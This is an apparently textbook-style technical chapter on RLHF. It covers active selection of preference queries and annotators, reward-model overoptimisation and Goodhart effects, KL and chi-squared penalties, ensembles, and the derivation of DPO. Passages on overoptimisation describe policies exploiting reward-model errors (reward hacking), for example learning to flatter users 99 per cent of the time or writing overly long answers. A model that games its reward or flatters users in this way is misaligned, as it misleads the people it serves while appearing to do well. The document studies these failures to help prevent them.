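An optimal design depends on predicted probabilities, which are poor guesses before any labels have come in. A developer who refits the reward model after every label can let the answers so far decide what to ask next. This is called active learning, and it runs in a loop:

1. Fit the reward model to the labels collected so far and estimate its uncertainty.
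2. Score each candidate query, which consists of a prompt and two responses.
3. Send the query with the highest score to an annotator.
4. Add the label to the data and return to step 1.

In practice developers usually send small batches, because annotators can't wait while a large model retrains.

### Two queries at fifty-fifty

The simplest score is the entropy of the predicted label, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It reaches its maximum of one bit when p = 0.5, so the rule picks the pair whose label the model predicts with the least certainty. But p can be 0.5 either because the model has no information about the pair or because it has strong evidence that people are evenly split.

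In the table below, m is the estimated difference in reward and s is its standard deviation, with a normal distribution for the uncertainty.

| Candidate pair | m | s | Predicted p | Entropy (bits) | Variance s² | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar topic | 0 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 4 | 0.33 |
| "Hello!" against "Hi there!" | 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
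| Probable favourite | 3 | 2 | 87% | 0.56 | 4 | 0.18 |

Entropy gives the first two pairs the same score. A few labels on the unfamiliar pair will usually move its prediction away from 50 per cent and lower its score. Labels on the two greetings leave the prediction near 50 per cent, so the rule keeps selecting that pair and spends more and more of the budget on a question annotators have already answered.

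The variance of the reward difference avoids this problem because it is small for the greetings. However, it can't distinguish the first pair from the third, where annotators will probably give the answer that the model predicts.

Expected information gain takes both problems into account. Stanford's slides define it as

entropy of the predicted label − average entropy of the label if the reward were known

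The second term is the annotators' own randomness, which no amount of data removes. For the greetings it is 0.99 bits, so there is almost nothing left to learn from comparing them. The slides describe the ideal query as one where the model is uncertain but a person can give a clear answer. When s is small, the gain is proportional to p(1 − p)s², so ranking pairs by gain gives the same order as the greedy D-optimal rule.

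In Thompson sampling, the developer instead draws one reward function at random from those plausible given the data, and finds the response with the highest reward under that function. A second draw gives a second response, and the annotator compares the two. Suppose the estimated rewards of three answers are 2 ± 0.5, 1.5 ± 0.5 and −3 ± 2. The variance rule would select the third answer, because its reward is the most uncertain. Thompson sampling would almost always compare the first two, because the third has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the best.

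None of these rules accounts for how hard a question is for the annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that informative queries can be unnatural, such as a choice between something very bad and something irrelevant. Labels on such queries may be noisier than the model predicts, in which case the developer gains less information than hoped.

### A good reward model or a good policy

Ignoring the third answer is sensible if the aim is a policy that gives good answers, and a mistake if the aim is an accurate reward for every answer. Theorists study the first aim as a contextual duelling bandit, a name that comes from slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round a prompt arrives, the algorithm picks two responses, and a label shows which one won. Regret is the reward lost by not giving the best response, added up over the rounds:

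Σₜ [ max over y of r(xₜ, y) − r(xₜ, yₜ) ]

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round goes to zero. Regret matters when the responses go to real users, who suffer from the bad ones. When the developer pays annotators to read the responses, a bad response during data collection costs the developer no more than a good one, so only the final policy's loss matters.

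A common way to keep regret low is optimism, or choosing the response with the highest plausible reward. Either the response is good, or the label shows that it isn't and the uncertainty shrinks. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) changes how an optimistic method samples its comparisons and proves a regret bound polynomial in all the model's parameters.

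### An example where random prompts fail

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a large loss on some prompt, no matter how the responses are chosen. The counterexample has N prompts, each with two responses, A and B. A's features minus B's are (1, 0) for N − 1 of the prompts and (−1/2, √3/2) for the other. The true coefficients are α(1/2, √3/2), so A's reward is α/2 higher on every prompt.

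If N = 10,000 and, as in the proof, α = 2 log(N − 1) = 18.4, the reward difference is 9.2 and annotators pick A 99.99 per cent of the time. With 500 random labels, the developer has a 90 per cent chance of missing the unusual prompt and seeing only labels that favour A. In that case, the best fit with a coefficient vector of length at most α is (α, 0). This fit gives A the higher reward on all the ordinary prompts, but on the unusual one it puts A's reward 9.2 below B's, so the policy picks B.

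Das and colleagues' method, Active Preference Optimization, queries the prompt and response pair whose reward difference has the largest standard error. In the example, its first two queries would cover both kinds of prompt, because after a label on one kind, the other has the larger standard error. If both labels favour A, the fitted coefficients are exactly right.

They prove that after T labels the method's loss on the worst prompt is at most of order

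d √(L/T)

where d is the number of features and L is one divided by the smallest p(1 − p) that any pair could have. This ignores logarithms and a factor for the size of the coefficients. If rewards can differ by up to 4, L is 57. In the counterexample it is about 100 million, so the bound promises nothing after 500 labels, and it takes the direct calculation to see that the method works there.

The loss in both theorems is the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, random selection loses less than 0.001 in the example. An average loss this small would hardly matter to a developer who cares about typical requests, but the loss on the worst prompt should matter to one whose rare prompts include medical emergencies.

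Das and colleagues also tested a batch version that leaves out p(1 − p). They used GPT-2 and a pool of 5,000 pairs of film reviews, with preferences simulated by a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on 250 chosen pairs was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. In a second experiment, with Gemma 2B and dialogue data from Anthropic, a policy based on 2,000 chosen labels beat one based on 2,000 random labels 60 to 40. They used an existing reward model both as the true reward and to judge the results. They had built the pool so that more than half of the pairs were near-ties, and they expected random selection to do badly on it.

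### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, decide whether to ask for a label on each arriving prompt, instead of searching a pool for the best query. Their algorithm draws one response at random and chooses the other optimistically. If the standard error of the reward difference is below a threshold, it uses the optimistically chosen response without asking for a label. Otherwise it draws a response from the current policy, asks for a label and updates the policy.

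Let g be the smallest gap in reward between a best response and any worse one, over all prompts. Ji and colleagues prove that the total regret is at most of order d²/g and the number of queries at most of order d²/g², ignoring logarithmic factors. Neither bound depends on the number of rounds. Each query reduces the uncertainty in some direction, and once all the standard errors are small compared with g, an optimistic estimate can no longer rank a worse response first.

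The algorithm must be given g, or at least try several values, and g may be tiny for text because most answers have a paraphrase that is very slightly worse. With ten features, d²/g² is 400 if g is 0.5, but a million if g is 0.01. The random first response is also wasteful according to Das and colleagues, who criticize earlier work for the same choice because annotators will nearly always prefer a reasonable answer to a random one.

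Ji and colleagues adapt the idea to language models in a version of DPO. They request a label only if the predicted reward difference is smaller than 1.5 in size, which means a predicted probability between 18 and 82 per cent. For the other pairs, they train the model on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label. This test is close to the entropy rule and has the same weakness. It would select the two greetings for labelling every time, whereas the theoretical version would stop selecting them once enough labels had brought the standard error below the threshold.

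They trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on a dataset of about 62,000 pairs and measured its average score on six public benchmarks. The paper describes the labels as human, but Zephyr is normally trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4.

| Method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
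| Selected pairs and pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Selected pairs only | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

The full method scored slightly higher than ordinary DPO with about half the labels. But nearly all of DPO's gain came from its first 35,700 labels, without any selection. Selection without pseudo-labels did no better than that, so the pseudo-labels probably account for the improvement. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, rose from 41.9 to 45.5. Without this benchmark, the full method would have scored below ordinary DPO.

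### Experiments with larger label savings

Thompson sampling needs a set of plausible reward functions to draw from. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues used an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra random input. Each value of that input gives a different reward function, and their predictions diverge where data are scarce. In experiments with simulated annotators, Thompson sampling with two draws needed far fewer queries than passive exploration, which samples responses without regard to uncertainty, and its advantage grew as the performance target rose. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also combined Thompson sampling with a reward model of this kind, and updated the policy as the labels came in.

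In a larger follow-up, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the biggest savings so far. They trained Gemma models with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched offline RLHF with 200,000. They expect a million labels with their method to match a billion with offline RLHF, but that extrapolates to 50 times as many labels as they used in this comparison. Unlike the baseline, their method updates both the reward model and the policy as labels arrive, adds a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal, and chooses queries by how much information they should provide. The tenfold saving comes from all these changes combined, so a developer who changed only the choice of queries should expect less.

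Melo and colleagues tested selection on existing human labels in 2024, using two datasets of comparisons between summaries. They found that picking pairs by the model's uncertainty alone selected many near-duplicates, so their method, BAL-PM, also spreads its choices over different prompts. It needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection on one dataset and 68 per cent fewer on the other. These savings are smaller than Asghari and colleagues', but they come from selection and were measured on real human judgements.

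Outside language models, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, compared six rules for choosing which pairs to compare when ranking pupils' work. They simulated 5 to 25 items with 5 to 30 comparisons per item, and repeated each setting 50 times. Three of the rules were random choice, random choice without repeats, and entropy. The other three were look-ahead rules, which calculate how the estimates would change after either answer and pick the pair that should change or improve the ranking most by some measure.

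Entropy recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise. It did better than the example of the two greetings would suggest because the task is different. At moderate noise, the better of two typical items in these simulations wins about 99 per cent of the time, so a prediction near 50 per cent usually reflects ignorance of the items' rewards rather than a near-tie. Near-ties also matter more when the goal is a complete ranking. At the highest noise level, where the better item wins about 88 per cent of the time, a look-ahead rule designed to separate the items' estimated rewards produced better rankings than entropy.

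### When random selection is good enough

One look-ahead rule, which tries to reduce uncertainty about the items' ranks, performed worst of the six at moderate noise, behind random choice. Together with Ji and colleagues' result for selection without pseudo-labels, this shows that a clever rule can easily lose its advantage.

The gain from active selection depends first on the pool of pairs. If the pairs are similar and each label carries between 0.15 and 0.25 units of information, with an average of 0.20, always picking the best pair saves only a fifth of the labels compared with random selection. The saving is very large in Das and colleagues' counterexample, where one prompt holds all the information about one feature. According to Stanford's slides, active selection should help most with diverse prompts, a large pool and a budget below 10,000 labels.

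The benefit of active selection also depends on how success is measured. Active selection shifts labels towards unusual prompts, which may not improve average performance, and a random sample of users' prompts already works well for average performance.

The estimate of uncertainty can also be poor. Simulations hide this problem when their annotators follow the fitted model. In a large network, the pairs with the highest scores may be garbled or mislabelled. Random selection avoids this problem because it needs no estimate of uncertainty.

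Mixing random queries with adaptive ones is a simple precaution. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues with 15 items and 450 comparisons, the entropy rule selected only 49 per cent of the pairs. Choosing 20 per cent of the queries at random raised this to 72 per cent and barely changed the accuracy of the ranking. Their proof that the estimates converge under adaptive selection requires every pair to keep receiving a share of the comparisons, which the random queries guarantee. Random queries also help in constructing valid intervals after adaptive sampling.

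### Generating responses for comparison

A developer can also control which responses the model generates for comparison, and usually draws both from the current policy. In 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed a different sampler, PILAF, for DPO and similar methods. In DPO, the policy's implicit reward is r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

For responses A and B, let Δ be the true difference in reward and Δ̂ the difference in implicit reward. To improve the true KL-penalised objective as fast as possible, a training step should correct each pair in proportion to

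π(A|x) · π(B|x) · (Δ − Δ̂)

A step on preference labels instead corrects a pair in proportion to how often it is sampled, times σ(Δ) − σ(Δ̂). When Δ̂ is close to Δ, the second factor is roughly p(1 − p)(Δ − Δ̂), with p = σ(Δ̂). Pairs with a clear favourite therefore count for too little. The sampler can compensate by drawing each pair with a frequency proportional to

π(A|x) · π(B|x) / (p(1 − p)) = π(A|x) · π(B|x) · (2 + exp(Δ̂) + exp(−Δ̂))

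This formula mixes two ways of sampling. The constant 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from π. The exponential terms correspond to drawing one response from a policy proportional to π · exp(r̂) and the other from one proportional to π · exp(−r̂). The first policy shifts π further from the reference policy, and the second shifts it back towards the reference. In practice, PILAF uses the two ways equally often and approximates the shifted policies one token at a time.

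Before normalisation, a pair with Δ̂ = 2 gets 2.4 times the extra weight of a tie. Labels on such pairs carry less information, but PILAF is designed to point the training step in the right direction for the policy, whereas a D-optimal design is meant to estimate all the coefficients precisely. With a small β the sampler changes little. If β = 0.1 and a response is ten times as likely under π as under π_ref, the first shifted policy multiplies its weight by only 1.26. Feng and colleagues' experiments used a reward model in place of human annotators, so they don't test whether people can judge the resulting pairs reliably.

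### Choosing who answers

The same question can be worth much more to one annotator's employer than to another's, because annotators differ in reliability. Under the reliability model, an annotator picks the better response with probability p = σ(κΔ), and the information about Δ in one label is

κ² p(1 − p)

| Reward difference Δ | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
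| 1 | 0.059 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

When two responses have equal rewards, one label from the most reliable annotator gives as much information about the difference as 36 labels from the least reliable. When the rewards differ by 3, the most reliable annotator is the worst choice, because they will almost certainly pick the better response, which shows only that the difference is large. A less reliable annotator's mistakes help show how large it is. For a given difference, the most informative annotator is one who picks the better response about 92 per cent of the time.

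*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Liu, Shi and Sun, chooses the query and the annotator together. The method computes κ² p(1 − p) δδᵀ for each query-annotator pair, where δ is the feature difference, and picks the pair that most increases the determinant of the information matrix. The researchers prove that with enough data the reward estimate has the smallest possible generalised variance (the determinant of its variance matrix). They then choose a policy using a cautious estimate of reward, which is lower where the uncertainty is greater, and prove that the policy's loss shrinks as 1/√T. The method did better than the existing methods they tested, both in simulations and in experiments with language models.

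If annotators charge different prices, a developer can compare them by dividing the information gain from each label by its price. Suppose a specialist with κ = 3 costs ten times as much as an ordinary annotator with κ = 1. The specialist's label gives as much information as nine ordinary labels on a tie and only two when the difference is 1, so the ordinary annotator is the better buy in both cases. If the ordinary annotator had κ = 0.5 and charged the same price, the specialist would be worth paying for on ties.

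A greater danger is that the method will stop selecting annotators who disagree with the majority. The developer has to estimate κ from labels, and, as explained earlier, the estimate can be near zero for someone with unusual but consistent preferences. Suppose this happens to three annotators out of ten. Since information depends on κ², they receive few further queries, and the next fit reflects the majority even more. Agreement among the remaining annotators rises, which makes the data look cleaner.

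The developer could not detect the mistake from the selected labels alone. To catch it, the developer can keep sending a random share of the queries to every annotator and repeat some of them later, since repeated labels distinguish careless annotators from those who disagree.

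## How estimation errors grow when a policy is optimised

Even with well-chosen queries and reliable annotators, a fitted reward contains errors. Suppose 16 responses to a prompt are equally good, and their estimated rewards have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is accurate on average, but if a developer picks the response with the highest estimate, they pick the one with the most positive error, and its estimate is too high by 1.77 on average. The average overestimate is 1.03 with 4 responses and 3.24 with 1,000.

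When responses differ in quality, part of the apparent gain is real. If the true rewards and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response out of 16 scores on average 2.50 above the mean, and half of that gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that with independent normal errors, the real share of the gain equals the variance of the true rewards divided by the variance of the estimates. Stronger selection therefore still improves the responses, but by less than the apparent gain.

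Selection on error shrinks the gain from optimisation, but extrapolation can turn it into a loss. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those the annotators compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one because it contained more information. A reward model that is linear in length will then give a very high score to a rambling answer of 2,000 words. Over-optimisation, a measurable form of reward hacking, occurs when the true reward falls while the estimated reward keeps rising.

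### An accurate fit that leads to a bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, separate the accuracy of a reward model from the quality of the policy it produces. They assume a linear reward with d known features. Let δᵢ be the feature difference in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of δᵢδᵢᵀ over the n comparisons. Leaving out some smaller terms, they prove that with high probability the maximum likelihood estimate η̂ satisfies

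√( (η̂ − η)ᵀ Σ (η̂ − η) ) ≤ C √(d/n) / γ

where C is a constant and γ is a lower limit on p(1 − p). The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences, taken over the training comparisons. More labels therefore make the model accurate on comparisons like those in the data. The bound promises nothing about a pair whose feature difference is rare or absent there.

The counterexample has one prompt and four responses. The third feature is zero for every response. Annotators compare A with B many times, but B with C only once. C is better than B, but the annotator making that single comparison has a 27 per cent chance of picking B. The table shows what happens when the annotator picks B and there are 1,000 labels comparing A with B, assuming that those labels give the second coefficient its true value of 0.1.

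| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Fitted reward minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −3.5 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −3.6 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.03 |

One label determines the first coefficient, which would go to infinity if Zhu and colleagues didn't limit the size of the coefficients. A policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward gives A, whose true reward is 1 lower than that of the best response, D. More labels comparing A with B don't help, so the average loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, even though the model fits almost every comparison in the data very well.

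### Pessimism and coverage

Pessimism means scoring each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. Let u be the average feature vector of a policy's responses minus the feature vector of some baseline response. Zhu and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

η̂·u − f · √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

where f is the error bound above. The last column of the table shows a simple version, with C as the baseline. A and B drop to the bottom because their advantage over C rests on one label. The rule picks C, which loses only 0.1. With 10,000 labels on A against B, D's score would rise to 0.06 and the rule would pick D.

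They prove that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most of order

(√(d/n) / γ) · √(u\*ᵀΣ⁻¹u\*)

where u\* is the vector u for the best policy. The second factor measures coverage, or how well the comparisons represent the responses that a policy would give. In the example it stays close to 1 for D, because D differs from C only in the feature that nearly all the labels measure. For A and B it grows as √n, which cancels the benefit of extra labels.

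The guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy well. It also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so pessimism does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. However, pessimism rejects an excellent response if the data contain little information about it.

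The guarantee also requires the reward to be linear in the right features. If the model rewards length instead of quality, more labels will shrink the pessimistic penalty without correcting the error. Zhu and colleagues note that developers may need to approximate the algorithm for neural networks, and suggest that keeping the policy close to its starting point has some of the same effect.

### How far best-of-N sampling moves the policy

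Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. It doesn't train the policy, but it changes the distribution of the responses that users see. To find the KL divergence from the reference policy, let u now be the share of the reference policy's responses that a given response outscores. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(N·uᴺ⁻¹). The average of log u is −1/N, which gives

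log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula log N − (N − 1)/N puts the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the original policy at about 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. It assumes that every draw is a different response with its own score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had long treated it as exact. For example, if a prompt has two equally likely answers, "yes" and "no", the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, even with a million draws, because selection can at most make the better answer certain. The formula is close to exact for long responses that rarely repeat.

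The divergence grows slowly because best-of-N can only pick from responses that the reference policy produces. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of N responses gets a higher reward-model score than a single response from the reference policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 94 per cent for N = 16.

### The first over-optimisation curves

Measuring over-optimisation with people would take a huge number of labels, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used these scores to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on the labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised against these models using best-of-N sampling or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In nearly every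 setting, the gold score first rose and then fell.

With D as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-N: D(a − bD)
- Reinforcement learning: D(a − b log D)

The best-of-N curve peaks at D = a/(2b). The gold score returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000, which makes the formula more convincing than one fitted after all the results were known.

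Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard two methods optimise.

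The decline also rules out independent normal errors as the full explanation, because selecting on such errors cannot lower the true reward. Human preferences might not produce the same curves, because the gold model was a network trained on human labels, with its own errors, and the smaller models shared its architecture.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with different models, using a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. But a quadratic in D fitted about as well, so the exact formula may not matter much.

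### Newer models and the number of labels

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear rule for how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then optimised over 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each reward model reached.

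The peak rose roughly linearly with √(log M). For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. But log M explained 99.0 per cent, which was almost as good a fit. When the researchers drew labels from the BTL model, which reversed about a third of them, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better. For the larger reward models, √(log M) generally fitted better, though not always by a significant margin.

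Returns diminish quickly on both curves. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

In their theory, the rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation s, and a share q of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that a policy with divergence K from the reference policy can improve the true reward by at most

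s √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } )

The first limit holds because a policy close to the reference policy can't favour good responses very strongly. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. The theory suggests allowing a divergence of about log(qM), so ten times as many labels would justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

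Real reward models use features to generalise to responses that nobody has labelled, which the theory doesn't allow for. The good fit therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels. Instead of training a policy, they imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 responses with the formula for the optimal policy, so the experiment could not include the strange new responses that a trained policy sometimes produces.

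### What the KL penalty protects against

The KL penalty limits how much normally distributed errors can inflate a policy's estimated reward. If the errors under the reference policy are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the estimate overstates the average reward of a policy with KL divergence K from the reference policy by at most s√(2K). This follows from the same inequality that Aouad and colleagues use for the first limit in their theorem. For best-of-16 sampling, the bound is 1.92s, close to the actual value of 1.77s.

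The penalty protects much less against errors on common responses. Suppose the reference policy flatters the user in half its answers, and the reward model scores flattering answers 1 higher than the others, although both kinds are equally good. A policy that always flatters has a divergence of only 0.69 from the reference policy. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy flatters 99 per cent of the time. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add in *Helping or Herding?* that staying close to the reference policy is less useful when the labelled responses came from a different policy, as they often do.

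An explicit penalty on divergence did not improve the trade-off in the 2022 experiments either. Gao and colleagues found about the same gold score at a given divergence with or without the penalty, so it acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Errors are more dangerous when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high estimated reward with a divergence close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference policy.

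For example, suppose an error larger than t has probability t⁻³ under the reference policy. An error above 10,000 then occurs once in a trillion responses. If a policy gives such a response once in 2,000 times, its estimated average reward is too high by at least 5, but its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.01. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same overestimate would require a divergence of at least 12.5.

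Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The scores of two open reward models they checked looked mostly light-tailed. For one of the models, they also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that 1 per cent of the time used the highest-scoring sequence they found would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Both models are now old, and light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are independent of the true reward. A reward model that overrates length, for example, violates independence if length is also related to the true reward.

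### Other divergences

Bounding the scores removes the heavy tail, though a policy can still exploit any error within the bounds. Another option is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages (π/π_ref)² under the reference policy and subtracts 1. If the errors have mean zero and standard deviation s under the reference policy, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the estimated average reward of a policy with chi-squared divergence X exceeds its true average reward by at most s√X. This holds even if the errors are heavy-tailed. The policy in the example, with a KL divergence of 0.01, has a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000.

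This penalty is just as severe for a rare response that is excellent as for one whose reward is overestimated. It also does little to prevent flattery, because raising the share of flattering answers from half to all gives a chi-squared divergence of only 1. If the errors have infinite variance, the bound is useless. Changing the divergence also doesn't help with every form of optimisation. Kwa and colleagues show that keeping only responses with estimated rewards above a high threshold, without any KL penalty, can fail in the same way when errors are heavy-tailed.

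### Ensembles and shared errors

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse when this works. If J reward models have errors with variance s² and average correlation c, the error of their mean score has variance

s² · ( 1/J + c(J − 1)/J )

Applied to the 16 equally good responses, with s = 1, the formula gives the following.

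| Reward models | Correlation of errors | Standard deviation of mean error | Average overstatement for the top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.25 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 5 models to 100 hardly helps, because averaging removes only the errors that the models do not share.

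Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the source of variation among reward models matters. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. On summaries, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on both summaries and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

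Ensembles of reward models gave better policies than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some failures persisted with every ensemble. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models had learned these preferences from the same data.

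How to combine the scores is less clear. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that a plain average is not conservative, since one model's large error can still raise it. It considers using the lowest score instead, or subtracting a multiple of the variance between models from the average. If at least one model does not overrate a response, neither does the lowest score. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the lowest score performed worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus one standard deviation. Because of the arbitrary shift c(x), each model can also use a different zero, which makes the lowest of several scores meaningless. They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

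Subtracting the disagreement between models is a rough form of pessimism, but it can't detect an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can do so. Models that all overrate confident answers by 1 give the same scores as accurate models would if confident answers really were better by 1. Finding the error takes outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks facts. If that evidence is noisy, its noise also looks like an error shared by all the models, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures with independent errors.

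The extra compute an ensemble needs is a smaller problem. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* found that one network with three output heads reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models. But the heads share all the other layers, so they probably make many of the same errors.

### Fresh labels on the current policy's responses

The most direct remedy for a shift in responses is to collect comparisons from the policy as it changes. In the example with four responses, the policy would start giving A and B, and annotators could compare them with C. Twenty more comparisons of B with C would reduce the chance that the fit favours B from 27 per cent to about 1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs whose feature differences are poorly covered by the existing data, which is close to the D-optimal rule.

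Unlike an ensemble, fresh labels can reveal an error that all the reward models share, provided the annotators don't share it. They can also show that an unfamiliar response is good, whereas a pessimistic method would avoid it. The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. For example, Asghari and colleagues reported a tenfold saving in labels, but they got it by combining fresh labels with other changes.

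Each round of labelling covers only responses from the current policy, and further optimisation changes that policy. If developers optimise for a long time between rounds, the policy may be exploiting a new error before anyone labels its responses. More seriously, new labels cannot correct annotators' own mistakes. If Ziegler and colleagues' annotators did take copying as a sign of accuracy, more labels from them would have reinforced that mistake.

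## Direct preference optimisation as a one-stage estimator

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) avoided training a separate reward model by using an exact formula for the best policy under any given reward. DPO is still maximum likelihood estimation under the BTL model, but it fits the parameters of the language model itself.

### From the objective to the loss

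For a single prompt x, the KL-penalised objective is

E over y ∼ π(·|x) of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Write π\* for the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), as in the first section, and Z(x) for its normalising constant:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Since π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) equals Z(x) π\*(y|x), the objective becomes

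β log Z(x) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π\*(·|x) )

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is negative unless π equals π\*, so the best policy is π\*.

This step needs the policy class to contain every distribution over responses, or at least π\* for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume such a class in their appendix. A language model has a finite number of parameters shared across all prompts, so it generally can't produce π\* for every prompt.

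The formula for π\* is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ responses of 100 tokens. DPO avoids computing the sum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The rewards of two responses to the same prompt both contain β log Z(x), which cancels in the BTL model like any other shift for the prompt:

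P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( β log( π\*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β log( π\*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) )

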